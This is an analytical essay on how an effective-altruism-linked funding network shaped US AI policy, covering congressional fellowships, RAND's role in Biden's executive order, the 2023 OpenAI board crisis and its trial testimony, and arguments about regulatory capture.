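Horizon and Open Philanthropy said that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, in which the organization said it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained this language when Bordelon looked. Open Philanthropy also wrote in the document that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview.

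The two positions are easier to reconcile than Bordelon's account suggests. The original call was open to people with interest, experience or relevant expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. Someone can fit that description and still think extinction is unlikely. But people who apply to a programme advertised this way are probably more worried than the average engineer, so the programme could lean towards its funder's view even if nobody asked applicants what they believed.

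Nobody has published a survey of the fellows' opinions, but the available evidence suggests a mixture. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Zwetsloot, who heads Horizon, said fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and that one had helped to run the government's free Covid test and mask programme. He naturally chose examples that helped his case.

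More broadly, Bordelon suspected that Open Philanthropy's funding of researchers at RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had made the think tanks' advice more uniform. CSET said some of its researchers emphasised the harms AI does now. CNAS said it took no institutional positions, and Levine said many grantees did not share the funder's concerns about catastrophe.

Bordelon conceded in an interview with Schreckinger (*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, 2023) that the grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject to study. He complained that so much money discouraged sceptics in Washington from going on record, and so produced an echo chamber. This is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence for it is people's silence. The two AI experts who criticised the network by name in the October investigation, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh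 Venkatasubramanian of Brown, both worked at universities outside Washington, which fits his account, but two people are too few to establish it.

### How an outside body can pay someone who works in government

Politico attributed the fellowships to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, non-profits and state or local governments. This legal basis is clear for the executive branch, and the rules are set out in the eCFR under *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, an agency may cover all, part or none of the cost, so the home organisation can end up paying for someone who works at a federal agency.

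The explanation looks incomplete for Congress. The regulations apply to executive agencies, courts and named legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, and the government's personnel office can add similar agencies. Senators' offices and committees are not on the list. Congressional fellowships seem to depend instead on each chamber's rules. The Senate's rules are in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains how both chambers apply their rules.

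| Workplace | What someone must disclose or sign | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency (IPA) | The employee, the agency and the home organisation sign an agreement before the work starts | Two years, with a possible extension of two more; federal conflict-of-interest laws apply |
| Senate | The supervisor reports who pays the fellow and how much; a full-time fellow who stays more than 90 days in a year agrees in writing to the Senate's code of conduct | No work on issues related to the interest of the company or industry that pays |
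| House | No report of pay or payer | No work that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor |

Government staff paid by outside groups were common long before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed fellows since 1973, and POGO had two of its own fellows on House committees when it published its review. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) noted that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

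Compliance with the rules was poor. POGO examined 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018, and found that about 14% omitted the source of the fellow's income. Of the science association's Senate fellows between 2008 and 2018, only 30% had filed both required forms. POGO also criticised a case in which the American Nuclear Society paid a fellow $60,000 in a year when he worked on an energy bill that the society had lobbied on and endorsed.

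Two ethics specialists objected to Horizon in the October investigation. One, Tim Stretton of POGO, said, "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress." He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. Horizon is not an AI company, but it is connected to the industry through its funder, Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic and one of whose leaders had married Anthropic's president. Levine denied that the funder or its grantees acted for financial gain.

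It is doubtful whether the fellowship broke the existing rules. According to POGO, Senate fellows cannot work on matters that touch the interest of the "individual company or industry" that funds them. That wording applies more clearly to a trade association than to a foundation with a cause. The House rule covers any benefit to the sponsor, which could be read more broadly. Politico did not report that either ethics committee had found a violation.

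The other specialist, David Skaggs, had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He argued that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a seemingly separate foundation. His suspicion about motive is unproven, since Zwetsloot gave an ordinary reason for setting up a new organisation, but his point about disclosure is sound. POGO found no requirement for sponsors to reveal their funders, so a fellow's Senate report could correctly name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy. The remedy would be to require every sponsor, including the scientific societies, to disclose its funders.

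### The licensing proposal

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND whom Politico described as a well-known effective altruist, wrote a detailed plan for Congress to require companies to get a government license before building or releasing certain advanced AI models. The aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. On 19 April he emailed the plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet."

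RAND confirmed the contents of the email. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished, and that RAND had strict guidelines to prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Alstott was asking lawmakers' staff to consider a large new power over an industry while keeping his name from the public, although researchers do circulate drafts privately and 40 staff in both parties had seen this one. The guidelines Hiday cited protect RAND's published analysis and may not cover a paper that its author says is not RAND's.

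Politico pointed out that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in the same month. The timing is weak evidence that the gift produced the proposal. Alstott had already taken a detailed plan around Congress by the 19th, so he must have started work on it earlier. He had also worked on technology policy in the White House before he joined RAND.

Bordelon also did not establish what the proposal achieved. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley later put licensing into their framework for AI legislation, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had also urged Congress to adopt it, in testimony far more prominent than an unpublished memo. Companies close to the network disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

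RAND's leaders also made their case publicly. Jason Matheny, its chief executive, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Alstott testified at a public Senate subcommittee hearing in September about the dangers of AI, especially for biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." This is the clearest recorded example of someone from the network affecting a lawmaker's view.

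### RAND and the executive order

The second investigation was about a rule that actually took effect. Section 4 of Biden's order covers "dual-use foundation models," very capable general-purpose models that could threaten national security. Developers had to tell the government about their training of such models, the results of safety tests, who held the model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and how they protected the weights from theft.

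Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz repeated these findings in a letter to RAND posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024). The Washington Examiner later quoted Matheny telling his staff at an internal meeting in October, days before the signing, that RAND's analysis had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected the following week.

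DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) carried RAND's reply that it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and that its role was to research important topics and share the results with policymakers. The dispute is therefore over the extent of RAND's involvement. Liberty Nation quoted an AI researcher who told Politico that a think tank which first proposes key provisions, instead of helping officials draft their own, has gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation." But governments often ask think tanks for ideas as well as drafting help, and officials remained free to reject RAND's proposals.

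Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about its work on AI. Some worried that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had been used to put effective altruist ideas into policy. Their worry deserves some weight because they knew the organisation from inside and had no obvious reason to help its critics, but it is evidence of what they feared, and they may not have seen the drafting themselves. Bordelon told Schreckinger that he objected to former officials' ties to an ideological movement associated with leading AI companies, not to their moving to a think tank close to the White House.

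Politico counted more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy to RAND in 2023, which matches gifts of $5.5 million in April for work on advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny used the April gift for a research fund and a programme to train people in technology policy. RAND received another $10.5 million in October, which he spread across the same two purposes, as well as RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). If the May and October gifts are separate, as their dates and purposes suggest, the year's total was about $26 million.

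Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all this money. Luke Muehlhauser, the official who recommended the April and October gifts, sat on Anthropic's board by October, and Matheny had joined Anthropic's trust in September. RAND said it had reviewed the trust seat for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake. No published evidence shows that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic asked for any provision of the order. Yet even if everyone involved behaved well, it would trouble an ethics officer that a company's director recommended large gifts to one of its trustees, whose staff then helped draft reporting rules for that company.

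Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological threats, gave the fullest defence. He told VentureBeat that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about work that RAND had done for decades. He had co-written a RAND report on how to protect model weights, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Nevo said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order, and that its rules on securing weights came from voluntary commitments the White House announced months before his report. This answers the suspicion that his report produced those rules, but it does not cover the drafts that Alstott supplied.

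Cruz also argues in his letter that the order adopted all six policy recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. A complete match is suggestive, but it does not show who influenced whom. Alstott may have recommended in public what he had already drafted for the White House, or what he knew officials were planning. The order also stopped well short of his April proposal, because it required developers to report to the government but not to obtain a licence.

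The evidence is therefore strongest that access shaped the text of a rule, and weakest that funding shaped anyone's beliefs. Matheny and Alstott held their views on AI before RAND received the money, and they had worked on the same issues inside the White House. Open Philanthropy's gifts gave people with those views staff, time and a respected institution from which to offer a busy government finished drafts. That is considerable influence, even if nobody changed their mind for money.

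The investigation also led a VentureBeat reporter to revisit her own work. She had interviewed Nevo about model weights for an article published the day before Politico's, but had not noticed the authors' ties to effective altruism, so she wrote a second article listing them. Nevo told her the ties were unsurprising because, until recently, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience had probably met them. His explanation is good, and it also means that a government seeking experienced advice in 2023 had few places to look outside the network.

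Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the stories. It gave another $2.5 million in 2024, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and later added $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

### Chip exports and Ben Buchanan

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, took up the subject again in 2025 and 2026, focusing on export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Its 2025 article drew on profiles Horizon had published of its fellows. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Both received offers to stay on in government.

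The Examiner also found that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped, so any part the fellow played in the bill is again an inference. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which complicates the picture of a left-wing network. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that host organisations alone decided what fellows did.

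The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on records about Ben Buchanan obtained through a freedom of information request. Buchanan had led a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and brought Buchanan in under the IPA to help shape AI policy. Buchanan later became a leading architect of the chip controls.

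The Examiner connected this to Anthropic through money and timing. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funds, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time that Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. But that was years after the two officials began work on the controls, so it is poor evidence that they made them for the company's benefit. Security officials who feared China's military use of AI had their own reasons to want the controls.

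The payroll records further weaken the charge. Georgetown University continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, but not for the work of the Horizon fellows. Buchanan said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner itself cautioned that his ties to CSET did not mean that the centre or its donors had dictated his opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

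In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, the most concrete of the conflicts, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was by then reportedly worth about $500 million.

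## What did the OpenAI board crisis change?

Five weeks after Politico's first article on the network in Washington, two OpenAI directors with long ties to that network helped to dismiss Sam Altman, the head of the company, which was the best known in AI. He returned within five days. The directors had said almost nothing about their reasons, and investors and commentators claimed that effective altruists had tried to take over OpenAI and slow it down. Most of the evidence that has come out since points to a dispute over honesty. Much of that evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026.

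### A company that answered to a non-profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in any subject, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital through a for-profit company, and by late 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion. The non-profit's board still controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors. The board's independent directors held no shares, so they had no financial reason to put profit ahead of the mission.

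Until the crisis, OpenAI's backers either praised this arrangement or ignored it. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that Microsoft's president had argued earlier that month that OpenAI's non-profit status made it more trustworthy than competitors such as Meta. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in the for-profit company, told a conference shortly before the firing that people "get hung up on structure."

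Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of CSET.

### From Friday to Wednesday

- **Friday 17 November:** OpenAI (2023) announces that Altman is leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship but is supposed to keep his job. He quits the same day, and three more people leave, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported.
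- **Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November:** Murati, the board's own choice, campaigns for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaces her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the company that became the video-streaming service Twitch.
- **Monday 20 and Tuesday 21 November:** Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threaten to quit unless the directors resign, and say they will join Altman on a new team at Microsoft. Sutskever changes sides and signs a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement. Shear also threatens to resign unless the board gives him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter's account of the shake-up. On Tuesday the board decides to rehire Altman and Brockman.
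- **Wednesday 22 November:** Altman is chief executive again. Toner and McCauley are off the board, and so is Sutskever.

### The directors' ties to effective altruism

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant put Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, but he had left by 2023. The four directors who remained after Altman's removal had very different ties to effective altruism. Semafor described them as follows.

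| Director | Ties to effective altruism | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Worked at Open Philanthropy and several other EA-linked organisations before CSET; on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI | Lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | On the boards of Effective Ventures and the Centre for the Governance of AI; William MacAskill had named her as one of the movement's "senior figures" | Lost her seat |
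| Adam D'Angelo | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his company Asana; had repeated similar worries about AI | Kept his seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Views on AI broadly sympathetic to EA; no organisational tie reported | Lost his seat |

Semafor counted three directors with "deep ties" to the movement, while Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter counted at least two. The difference is D'Angelo, whose ties were through an old colleague and a shared boardroom. Those ties are worth disclosing, but such acquaintances are weak evidence of what he believed.

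Two months before the crisis, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists" and that their dealings with the movement were mostly about AI safety. This is hard to accept in McCauley's case, given her role at Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The denial was useful to OpenAI while it was defending its directors, but became awkward once outsiders blamed the movement for the directors' actions.

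Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves. A majority of the six-person board was four, so they needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever.

### The story of a plot

The board gave no example to support its conclusion. Its statement mentioned neither effective altruism nor any danger from OpenAI's products, but it restated the company's mission, which left room for people to guess that the directors had seen something frightening or wanted to slow the company down.

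Commentators quickly speculated that effective altruism was behind Altman's firing. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup," the board had "torched $80B of value." ("Decel" is a mocking term for someone who wants to slow technology.) *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quoted him, compared Altman's fall with Sam Bankman-Fried's, and predicted that the affair would make the movement even less popular. In the news outlet The Information, Khosla, who had made light of OpenAI's structure a few days earlier, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Semafor said the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms."

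Some of these writers hedged. Armstrong's sentence began with "if", and Roberts admitted that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed. But the story was plausible because the directors' ties were real, Politico had just made the wider network famous, and a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier. The people who stood to lose money also had a reason to prefer the explanation that fanatics had acted without cause.

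### Evidence on the directors' motive

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board fired Altman because of a "loss of trust" between them, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also judged that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

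O'Brien and Hadero noted that OpenAI did not release WilmerHale's full report. The finding that fear about OpenAI's products did not cause the firing needs some caution, because the company had an obvious interest in telling customers so. It had no such interest in confirming WilmerHale's finding that the old board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" does not show that firing him was unreasonable, because a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss.

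Toner gave her own account in May 2024. She had co-written a paper, published in October 2023, that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman was furious and "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. Altman had some reason to be angry, since directors rarely publish comparisons that favour a rival company, but Toner's complaint was about the alleged lying. She also said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him, so by her account the quarrel over the paper cannot have been the origin of the decision.

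The fullest evidence came from Musk's lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable mission by turning OpenAI into a money-making business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's 2023 firing because Musk wanted the court to remove him from the company's leadership.

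Toner testified by video that the directors had acted because of "a pattern of behavior", not any single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she said the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. She also said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

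Sutskever largely confirmed this. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and, at the board's request, had prepared a document on Altman's dishonesty. The document, which he had put at 52 pages in an earlier deposition, described a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman set executives against one another. Sutskever said he later backed Altman's return because he feared the company would collapse. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reported his view that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

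Murati is the most useful witness, because she disagreed with the firing. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. Yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She feared the company would fall apart. Her evidence supports the directors' view of Altman's behaviour but counts against their decision to fire him.

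Another former director who voted for the removal described a "toxic culture of lying" in testimony, according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without properly telling the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her account carries less weight on its own.

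Altman denied being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer questioned him about the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

All of these witnesses had personal interests at stake. The former directors were defending the most criticised decision of their careers, and Murati and Sutskever both run their own AI companies. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion, and he had nothing to gain financially from harming its chief executive. The witnesses also agreed on the main point, although they had ended up on different sides of the dispute.

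The court did not decide whether they were right, so the testimony about 2023 is sworn evidence on which no court has ruled. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He said he would appeal.

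### Candour and safety

WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for Sam Altman's firing can be misleading, because safety and honesty were hard to separate at OpenAI. The directors' job was to make sure that powerful AI benefited humanity, and they depended on the chief executive to tell them what the company was building and how it tested it. If he misled them, they could not do that job, whether or not any particular product was dangerous.

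One episode from Murati's testimony raises concerns about both Altman's candour and safety. OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Dupré (2026) wrote in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Altman had wrongly told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, Murati answered no. Her testimony does not establish that the directors knew of the episode when they voted, or that it influenced them.

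In a deposition reported by Courthouse News, Toner also said the original non-profit mission was "deeply related" to safety. The directors' beliefs about AI therefore had something to do with the firing. People who think AGI could be catastrophic will probably tolerate less evasion from the person building it. But that is very different from planning to stop AI, and the board's first choice of interim chief executive had led the development of ChatGPT.

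Sutskever confirmed at the trial that after Altman's removal the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. This meeting fits the story of a plot better than any other fact, because Anthropic had the closest ties to effective altruism of the leading AI companies and Toner had praised its approach to safety weeks earlier.

A less sinister reading is possible. The directors had lost their chief executive and several senior researchers, and may have looked for the nearest organisation that could run a laboratory and shared their concern for safety. Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea of a merger. OpenAI's research would have continued after a merger, under other managers. The talks suggest that some directors were willing to hand OpenAI to people they trusted more than Altman. They do not explain why the board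 fired him. Sutskever's and Murati's evidence indicates that the firing began with complaints by his own executives.

### The case against safety-minded directors

AI safety lost its place on the board of OpenAI, the company that mattered most to the field. D'Angelo remained, alongside Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board, which also added three executives with experience of large organisations, including a former head of the Gates Foundation. The board also created a whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission. These reforms are sensible, but a director who doubted the chief executive after this would know that the last attempt to remove him had failed.

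In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He said this had happened "over the past years", so the shift he described began while Toner and McCauley were still directors.

Critics concluded more broadly that people who worry about AI catastrophe should not hold power over companies. They had good evidence about how these directors behaved. WilmerHale found that the board had rushed, had not told important stakeholders in advance, and had not completed a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Semafor cited an early report that they had apparently not thought they needed advice from lawyers or communications specialists, and saw this as an example of the movement's habit of ignoring outside expertise.

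The evidence supports a charge of incompetence against the board better than it supports a general conclusion about the AI safety field. The chief executive of Quora and OpenAI's own chief scientist also backed the removal, and neither was an inexperienced outsider. Boards with no ties to a philosophical movement also fire executives hastily. Still, the field could not easily dismiss the criticism, because FTX had already damaged its reputation for foresight and two of its senior people had now failed to foresee that employees would follow a popular leader.

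The directors' silence made the damage worse. They had a 52-page document, yet could not give an explanation that satisfied even Murati and Shear, the two people they chose to run the company. They may have been protecting executives who had spoken in confidence, or they may have feared a lawsuit. The public learned about the directors' friends and former employers before it learned what they accused Altman of, and a jury did not hear Sutskever and Murati describe his conduct until May 2026.

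A few people defended the board at the time. An entrepreneur close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the board had been "incredibly principled and brave" to confront Altman, although it had failed to explain itself. The entrepreneur also doubted that a board of "normal tech people" would take safety seriously.

### The case for law

The crisis also strengthened the argument, accepted by many in the AI safety field, that AI companies should not be left to govern themselves. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who had also put millions into EA-linked groups, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them to work as intended. The Economist, writing from outside the movement, drew the same lesson and argued that elected governments had a better claim than company boards to act for humanity.

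The board lost even though it controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, at will. Much of the company's value lay in its employees, who could leave together, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Had they gone, they would have continued the same work inside an ordinary corporation, where no non-profit board could supervise them. Standing firm would therefore have defeated the board's purpose. In practice, the directors could remove Altman only if staff and investors accepted it, which made the board a poor safeguard against decisions that staff and investors favoured.

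A law has less of this weakness, if any, because employees cannot escape it by moving to another firm in the same country. But one failure is weak evidence against every form of company governance, and a board that had gathered its evidence openly, consulted the staff and explained itself might have won. Tallinn's warning also applied to his own investment in Anthropic, whose trust was a voluntary arrangement too.

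The crisis came too late to affect President Biden's executive order or the Bletchley summit, but negotiators in Brussels were still working on the EU's AI Act. People there could cite the crisis as a failure of a voluntary scheme if they wanted binding rules, or as a case of AI safety people misjudging a company if they distrusted the field. Politicians tend to pick examples that suit views they already hold, so even a speech that cited OpenAI would be weak evidence that the crisis had changed a vote.

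OpenAI's 2025 conversion of its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit, is a better test of what law can add. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) described months of tense exchanges with California's attorney general, after which OpenAI agreed that its non-profit foundation would keep control. The attorney general had influence over OpenAI that employees could not remove by threatening to resign. But the foundation kept the same formal control over the company that the old board had held when it dismissed Altman.

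## Do the charges of regulatory capture and distraction hold up?

The OpenAI crisis gave the AI safety field a stronger argument for binding rules, but since the spring of 2023 opponents had been saying that the field's proposed rules would serve the wrong people. One charge was regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated firms or another narrow interest instead of the public. The other was distraction, meaning that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does. The charges often appeared together, although the people who made them wanted very different policies.

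### Three groups of critics

Researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems wanted more regulation, but aimed at different problems. Deborah Raji said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, called effective altruists' fears "speculative science fiction". In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and linked them to twentieth-century eugenics. They wanted developers to build systems that have defined tasks and that engineers can test.

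Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, wanted less regulation. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described AI as a technology that people own and control "like any other", and dismissed killer robots as something from the movies. He thought the fear was a moral panic that large companies would exploit. He shared the ethics researchers' suspicion of large AI companies, but the manifesto he published that October listed "tech ethics" as an enemy, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported.

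Effective accelerationism, an online movement whose name plays on "effective altruism", held that people should speed up technological progress. By December 2023 it was well enough known that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, criticised it at a defence forum. Advocates of open-source AI had a more practical concern. They wanted developers to remain free to publish model weights, so that anyone could run or modify a model. Developers cannot recall published weights, so a rule that held them responsible for every later use could end the practice.

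Many conservatives feared government control of speech and industry. A government that can refuse permission for a model may also try to control its output. Andreessen made this argument too (Gordon 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order, which they accused of imposing left-wing ideas on AI, and called for AI development rooted in free speech. But conservatives were divided, and Senator Josh Hawley supported licensing.

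The speech complaint doesn't fit the AI safety field's proposals well, because they mainly concerned weapons, the theft of models and loss of control. The parts of Biden's order that dealt with discrimination reflected the ethics researchers' concerns instead. A licensing body with vague powers could still abuse them, whatever its founders intended, so the objection has some force against a badly drafted law.

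No policy could have satisfied all these critics. A ban on discriminatory outputs would have pleased Raji and confirmed conservative fears, while leaving developers alone would have eased those fears and displeased Raji. Raji and Andreessen did agree that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Because they agreed on so little else, that claim deserves a careful test.

### What economists mean by capture

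The Chicago economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. Companies want things from the state, above all a barrier against new competitors. They often succeed because a few companies share the benefits of such a rule, while its costs are spread thinly across many people. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to five companies. Each company gains $20 million a year and can afford to lobby, while each consumer loses only a dollar and has little reason to complain.

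Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could defend the law by citing the Baptists, and the two groups never needed to meet.

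Andreessen applied the comparison of Baptists and bootleggers to AI, with Prohibition as his example. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly fear catastrophe and the bootleggers are companies that would gain from rules. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and said that the bootleggers win, getting regulatory capture and a cartel. He repeated the comparison that July on a podcast sponsored by his own firm (Fortune, 2023).

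Yandle's theory explains why a law attracts support. It does not show that the law is bad, because the Baptists could have been right about Sunday drinking even though bootleggers profited from the ban. The investors' charge therefore needs more than a coincidence of interests. It depends on four claims:

- The proposed rules would burden small developers more heavily than large ones.
- The leading AI companies wanted such rules and pressed for them.
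- Warnings from the AI safety field helped the companies to get them.
- The resulting rules left the public worse off.

### Who would pay for the rules

Regulation favours large firms when much of its cost is fixed. Suppose every developer must test its models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and file reports, at a cost of $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. The burden is that cost divided by the developer's annual spending on AI. The figures below are hypothetical.

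| Annual spending on AI | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if the rule covers only developers that spend $200 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10 million (50%) | Nothing |
| $200 million | $10 million (5%) | $10 million (5%) |
| $2 billion | $10 million (0.5%) | $10 million (0.5%) |

If the rule covers everyone, the small developer has to raise its spending by half and may give up. The largest developer barely notices the cost and may welcome the rule, since it could remove a competitor for $10 million a year. If the threshold exempts the small developer, it pays nothing and gains a slight advantage.

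The threshold exempts smaller companies, but they still face the barrier when they grow. A company whose spending rises from $199 million to $200 million owes the full fixed cost of $10 million. That is 5% of its spending, the largest share any company would owe. Legislators could protect growing companies by raising the threshold, but this would exempt more models that might be dangerous. Keeping the largest share below 1% would require a threshold above $1 billion.

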